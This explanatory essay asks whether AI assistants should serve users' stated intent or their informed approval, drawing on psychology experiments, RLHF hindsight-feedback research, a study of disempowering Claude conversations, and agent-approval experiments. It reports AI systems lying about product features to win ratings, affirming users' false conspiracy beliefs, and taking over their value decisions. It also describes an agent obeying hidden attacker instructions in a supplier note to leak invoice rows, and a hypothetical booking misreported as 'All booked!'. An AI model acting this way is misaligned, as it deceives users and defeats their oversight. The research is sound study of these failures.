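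Maya would certainly notice if her assistant booked her a train to the wrong city, but she might not notice if it booked a window seat after she had asked for the aisle. She might even explain that she likes the view. Approval given afterwards is therefore least reliable for the small details of a request, where a person had a definite intention but didn't care enough to remember it.

### Growing fond of what can't be changed

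People can also come to like a result more without being wrong about anything. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to take and develop black-and-white photographs. Each student made two prints, kept one and gave up the other. Some could change their minds over the next few days, while for others the choice was final.

Among the 25 students who later rated their prints, those whose choice was final came to like the print they kept more, relative to the other print, than those who could still swap. The difference was moderately large (a correlation of 0.45). It remained about a week after the chance to swap had ended, but was then only marginally statistically significant. Another 30 students, who predicted how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

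The students whose choice was final knew this in advance, so they may have chosen more carefully. To rule that out, Gilbert and Ebert asked 60 people to rank nine art posters and then choose between their third and fourth favourites to take home. The participants learned only afterwards whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Of the 29 who ranked the posters again 15 minutes later, those who could not exchange their poster moved it up the ranking, while those who could did not. Yet when the researchers described the experiment to 89 other students, 66 per cent said they would rather be in the group that could exchange.

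Each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The students also got a poster they had chosen, so the experiments changed how strongly they approved, not whether their approval matched their intent. But the strength of approval matters for a helper that picks whichever option scores highest. Both groups knew the same things about the posters, and the group that couldn't return them liked them more. An idealization therefore has to specify whether the person can still undo the result, as well as what they learn and when they answer.

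Without that detail, an assistant that aims for Maya's highest rating would have a reason to buy her a nonrefundable ticket. Most people would rather have the refundable one. As in Harman's cases of later gladness, if Maya grew fond of a result she couldn't change, that would not be evidence that she had wanted it to be unchangeable.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments gave people full information. Decision aids raised knowledge by about 12 points out of 100, and America in One Room lasted a weekend. The card trick records what people chose but then misinforms them about it. Patients and voters receive accurate information, but they usually don't first make a request whose purpose and limits are recorded.

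A direct test would combine these two kinds of experiment. Participants would make a real request, such as asking an assistant to book a trip, and answer questions about it: what is the trip for, what if the train is cancelled, what if your sister doesn't want you there? The researchers would then randomly assign them to learn either facts about how to achieve their goal or facts that might change the goal. Finally, they would show participants several possible results, including some that nobody had asked for, and say honestly where each came from. Participants would answer two questions about each result: "Do you approve of this?" and "Is this what you meant?"

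The answers would show how often informed people approve of something they did not intend, and how often they reject something they did intend, at least for ordinary requests and small amounts of information. They would also show whether people who learn a fact that changes their goal still report their original intent correctly. The choice-blindness results give some reason to doubt that they do.

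The preliminary questions could create the intentions they are meant to measure. Someone who has never wondered whether she would go to a lunch where she wasn't welcome may decide when a researcher asks, just as a patient may form new values while filling in a decision aid. Some participants would therefore have to skip the questions, so that researchers could check whether asking people what they meant had changed what they later approved of.

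## Evidence from training and using AI systems

A direct test would record what people meant separately from what they approve of. Developers who train an AI assistant on people's ratings have only a record of approval unless they also collect one of intent. The missing record doesn't matter when someone gets what they asked for and likes it, because the response is then good by either standard. But if every training example is like that, the assistant has no basis for learning one standard rather than the other.

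Suppose a developer trains Maya's assistant on past bookings, each marked "good" or "bad". The assistant could learn to aim for what she meant, what she would approve of if informed, or whatever makes her thank it immediately.

| What the assistant does | Did she mean it? | Would she approve if informed? | Does she thank it on the spot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the ordinary seat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
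| Books a train that arrives after lunch, and tells her so | No | No | No |
| Books the ordinary seat, though her sister's message would turn her against it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adds flowers for her sister | No | Yes | Yes |
| Books first class at ten times the fare and reports only "All booked!" | No | No | Yes |

Ten thousand bookings like those in the first two rows would fit all three aims perfectly, so they could not distinguish the aims. The seat she would turn against and the flowers come from the two middle cells of the four-way table, so they separate what she meant from what she would approve of. The first-class seat separates both from her thanks. If the marks were reliable, any two of these three bookings would be enough to distinguish all three aims.

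A learner might start by treating "what Maya meant" and "what she would approve of if fully informed" as equally likely explanations of the raters' marks. Ten thousand ordinary bookings would leave the odds at 1:1, because each is as probable under one explanation as under the other. A booking with flowers that is marked "bad" would change the odds. Raters who make a mistake one time in five would give that mark with a probability of 0.8 if they go by what Maya meant and 0.2 if they go by her informed approval, so the odds become 4:1 in favour of what she meant. After three such bookings, all marked "bad", the odds are 64:1. Real neural networks don't do this calculation. They may learn whichever aim is easier, and three unusual bookings among ten thousand may barely affect them.

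Somebody also has to grade the odd bookings. The grade for the flowers depends on whether the developer asks Maya how pleased she is with them or whether she requested them. A developer who asks only the first question has chosen approval over intent, perhaps without noticing.

Developers can also look beyond behaviour by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. They would give the model stories in which what a person meant differs from what that person would approve of, then check whether one probe can recover what the person meant and another what they would approve of. Success would show that the model carries information about both, but not which one it acts on. To find that out, developers would have to alter one of the two representations and see whether the model's choices changed.

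### Rating the television after it arrives

The usual way to train on ratings is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that people often rate advice before they know how it turned out. If an assistant tells a customer that a television is perfect for her, she will rate the conversation highly because she expects to like the television. Training on her rating therefore rewards the assistant for raising her expectations, whether or not the television is any good.

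Their remedy is *hindsight feedback*, in which the rater sees the consequences before giving a rating. Letting real people make bad purchases for the sake of training would be expensive and hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. A language model works out what the customer would buy after the conversation and what she would find when it arrived. In a simplified form of their notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

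immediate value = E[U(s; θ)], with s drawn from what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U(s; θ)], with s drawn from what the simulator predicts

Here, s is the state of the world, θ is what the customer cares about, and U is how well things go for her. The simulator may be wrong about televisions, but it predicts without seeing what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading her about the screen.

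Since θ is the same on both lines, hindsight changes only beliefs about the world, as it did for Fred when he learned which box held the diamond. Liang and colleagues thus assume that learning doesn't change a person's ends. The assumption is reasonable for televisions, but it means their mathematics can't be used to work out what hindsight does to somebody like Maya after she reads her sister's message.

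They trained two small open models from Meta's Llama family as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, the adviser could see a table with the price and eight features of each of three options, but the customer could not. A larger Llama model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. There were 10,000 training examples for each kind of advice.

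To check the results, the researchers scored each purchase on a measure they call *true utility*. A customer who needs an 8K screen and buys a television without one scores −1, and a customer who buys nothing scores 0. A customer who buys a suitable television scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid, so she scores 0.8 if she paid £1,000 and the cheapest was £800.

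As training on immediate ratings went on, the simulated shoppers became more satisfied, but their true utility fell below zero, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the adviser trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of the three televisions had 8K screens when none did. The adviser trained on hindsight ratings told her the truth. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course scenarios.

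Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping advisers with 200 people online. Each participant received a requirement, such as an 8K screen, asked one of the advisers about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, gave a second rating, and chose whether to keep the item or return it.

| Result | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on hindsight ratings |
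|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers looked equally good on the first rating alone. For the adviser trained on immediate ratings, that rating had no significant correlation with true utility, so a satisfied customer was no more likely to have bought the right thing. For the other adviser the correlation was significant, presumably because its customers' satisfaction was based on accurate information.

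Hindsight training brought people closer to what they had set out to get, as well as pleasing them more later. True utility compares each purchase with a requirement set before the conversation began. Most rating data lack such an independent record of intent. But the researchers chose the requirement, so no participant could discover that she had never really cared about 8K, or that she cared more about getting a television her mother could operate. Buyers also learned only whether the item met the requirement, so their second rating came close to answering "Is this what you asked for?" The result is good evidence that people's informed approval follows their goal when the goal stays fixed and the new facts concern only how well they achieved it.

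The paper barely addresses outcomes that change people so that they become glad of them. If the pharmacist who gave Mary sugar pills asked her for a rating in hindsight, he might wait until the child was three and get a very good one. Training on such ratings would not reward an assistant for misdescribing a television, but it could reward making customers easier to please. The equations rule this out by holding the customer's preferences (θ) fixed, but real conversations may change them. People who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating, so an adviser would not have been rated lower for talking someone out of a bargain.

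The training also affected behaviour outside the shopping task. On a set of general tests, the model trained on hindsight ratings avoided made-up facts more often than the original model (an average score of 0.50 against 0.44) and was slightly less inclined to flatter, while the model trained on immediate ratings was slightly worse on both. So the first model seems to have learned something broader than a rule about shopping. But truthfulness serves both what people intend and what they would approve of if informed, so these tests can't show which of the two the model learned to serve.

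### Thumbs up for advice that people came to regret

Outside experiments, people bring their own goals and may or may not find out the consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three forms of what they call *disempowerment potential*: the user could come away with false beliefs about reality, hand over moral judgments to Claude, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values.

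According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation with Claude in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. In some of these, Claude told users they were right that relatives and intelligence services were conspiring against them. In others, it called a partner "toxic", or wrote complete romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it appeared in around 8 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent of conversations about software development.

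Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than the average conversation. This was true of all three forms and consistent across topics.

The share of thumbs up fell well below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted on the advice, or adopted its value judgments, against their own values. It stayed above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of the belief, and most still held it.

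The comparison sets some conversations beside others and does not follow anyone from a first rating to a second, so it doesn't quite show that people approved at first and disapproved once they knew better. Part of the result also comes from how distorted actions were identified. The classifier often relied on the user's regret, in remarks along the lines of "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write such remarks to a chatbot are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

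The regret is still evidence of what people meant, though it can have several causes. Suppose Tom asks Claude for a message that will make his former girlfriend take him seriously, sends it, and regrets it. He may regret it because she blocked him, which means the message served his purpose badly. He may have realised that he doesn't want her back, which means he has changed his mind. Or he may regret it because he would never talk to anyone like that. In that case the message crossed a limit he hadn't stated and wasn't what he meant, even though he read it before sending it. "It wasn't me" suggests this third cause, but a thumbs down would record all three in the same way.

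Hindsight feedback depends on the person learning what was true, as the people who kept their false beliefs show. Liang and colleagues told their buyers whether the television had an 8K screen. But when a man wrongly thinks his neighbours are spying on him, nobody he trusts tells him they aren't, and he may take everything that happens next as confirmation. He is no better informed when he gives his approval later, but an idealization that specifies only when a person answers would still count it.

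A high rating for a disempowering conversation also doesn't have to mean that the user got something they didn't intend. Anthropic stresses that users usually seek these outputs, with requests such as "write this for me", and accept them with little resistance. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who wants Claude to decide whether she should move out, and gets a firm answer, gets what she intended and approves of it. If something has gone wrong, it is that her request doesn't match her values, which Sharma and colleagues define as deeper principles that hold across situations. Their study measures distance from those values, and a sincere request can still be far from them.

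Observational data have other problems. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, so they missed anyone who acted on the advice and never came back to mention it. A thumbs up applies to a whole conversation and doesn't show how the same user would have rated a different answer. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the users studied may differ from users of other assistants.

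The classification has weaknesses because AI models did it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation set that people had also rated, more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. An error of one level can move a conversation between mild and moderate, and the comparison of thumbs ratings depends on that boundary. The filter also removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

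Such errors matter more because severe cases are rare. The classifier found severe potential for false beliefs in 76 of every 100,000 conversations. If it had wrongly flagged just 50 harmless conversations in every 100,000, about two-thirds of the severe cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The direction of the difference in ratings is probably more reliable than the rates, since random misclassification would tend to shrink a difference between groups rather than create one.

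Sharma and colleagues tested whether a *preference model* would teach an assistant to take over people's decisions. Developers train such a model to predict which answers people prefer, then use it to reward the assistant during training. The researchers generated 360 prompts that invite a disempowering answer, for instance by asking Claude what to do, and sampled 32 answers to each. They then took the answer that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger batches. If the model favoured disempowering answers, the chosen answers should have become more disempowering as the batches grew, and if it penalised them, less. Neither happened to any great extent, so the model gave an assistant little extra reason either to make people's decisions for them or to hand those decisions back. However, the prompts were artificial, and developers had trained this preference model to favour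 helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it didn't simply reproduce user ratings like these.

### Approving one step at a time

A chatbot's user can read the whole answer before approving it, but AI agents carry out long tasks and commonly ask for approval only before a step with consequences outside the system. The user then approves or rejects that step, often without seeing how it fits with the earlier ones.

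*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is the right recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so the user approves, unaware that the file contains the raw rows she had ruled out sending.

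In November 2026 Hossain and colleagues reported an experiment on how to word such requests. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about whether to let an agent proceed. Half of the proposed actions broke a restriction that the user had set, and half were harmless. The volunteers were divided equally among four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Forbidden actions approved (of 120) | Harmless actions approved (of 120) | Ratio of the approval rates |
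|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 66 | 110 | 1.7 |
| The exact next step | 52 | 108 | 2.1 |
| The exact next step, the user's restriction, and a log of earlier steps | 39 | 105 | 2.7 |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 29 | 103 | 3.6 |

The last column gives the approval rate for harmless actions divided by the rate for forbidden ones, much like the ratios for the choice-blindness experiments. When people were given a short description, their approval was weak evidence that the action respected the user's restriction. When they were given all the facts in an organised form, that evidence was about twice as strong.

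The prompt that did best quoted the restriction in the user's own words and stated the combined effect just above the buttons, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. People had to work out for themselves that this was forbidden.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log also quoted the user's restriction, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of restating what the user wanted from the benefit of showing what the agent had done. The gain from stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced approvals of forbidden actions by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on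 several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each prompt.

People also took longer to decide when they had more to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the combined effect. Somebody who has to approve forty steps a day may not keep spending that long on each one, especially if nearly all of them are harmless. In the experiment, half the steps were harmful, and the volunteers were presumably prepared to look for trouble.

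As with the televisions, the researchers set the restriction. The volunteers had to decide whether an action broke someone else's rule, and had no stake in whether the auditor saw the invoices. A real user might read the prompt and reply, "Oh, send them, she'll need the details anyway." That would be a sensible change of mind, but Hossain and colleagues would have counted it as an error. Their results therefore show that better information helps people recognise a departure from a stated intent. The experiment could not measure whether people with that information would still want what they had originally asked for.

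Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that traces the origin of each file, this time without human reviewers. Two small AI agents carried out forbidden actions in 6 and 7 of 120 runs when the software could block suspicious steps, compared with 52 and 58 when it couldn't. With blocking, each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks. In a check on 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the software caught 69 for one of the agents. When it had to rely on a general idea of what people tend to object to, instead of the user's own restriction, it caught only 30 and raised three times as many false alarms.

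### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 and put faithfulness to human intent first. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling this value "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI explains it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", which is broader than actual intent. Maya's sister matters to her, and a weekend in Paris would help her pursue that better than a train ticket would. Taken alone, OpenAI's explanation would fit an assistant that treats a request as a clue to what the person cares about and acts on that clue.

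Other parts of the guidance limit such an assistant. Users direct the model's work within boundaries that OpenAI and each application's developers set. The model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what someone intends, but as Mowshowitz reads the new text, this background should not override the details of a request. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI worries, as Berlin did about rulers, that this replaces a person's judgment with somebody else's.

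According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec calls for the model to check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection, or when there is a new opportunity they might want. These situations correspond closely to the two middle cells of the four-way table. Maya asked for a seat on the train but might not endorse it given her sister's message, and Paris is an opportunity she might want. OpenAI tells the model to ask in these cases rather than favour either intent or approval. Asking is close to the warning in the Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy and has the same limits. The invoice experiment adds another limit, because a question helps only if it gives the person the facts that matter.

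OpenAI applies the approach to developers' instructions and its own, "including those in this document". So a model that predicts OpenAI will regret one of its own rules may say so, but it must not act as if the rule had already been repealed.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. He thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the contrast. A rule can require a model to ask before it buys flowers, while an approach based on character relies more on the model's judgment about whether this particular person would approve of it buying them without asking.

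That doesn't necessarily make such a model more likely to overrule people. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic at the time, argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering the user, "however well-intentioned" it is. They make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first. Their paper is research, not company policy, but on this point it matches OpenAI's warning about deciding what someone "really" wants.

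Documents like these describe how a company wants its models to behave, but developers still have to produce that behaviour through training and examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point the same way, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Booking Maya an ordinary seat on the 9 a.m. train is a similar case, because an assistant would do it whether it cared about what she meant, what she would approve of, or being thanked.
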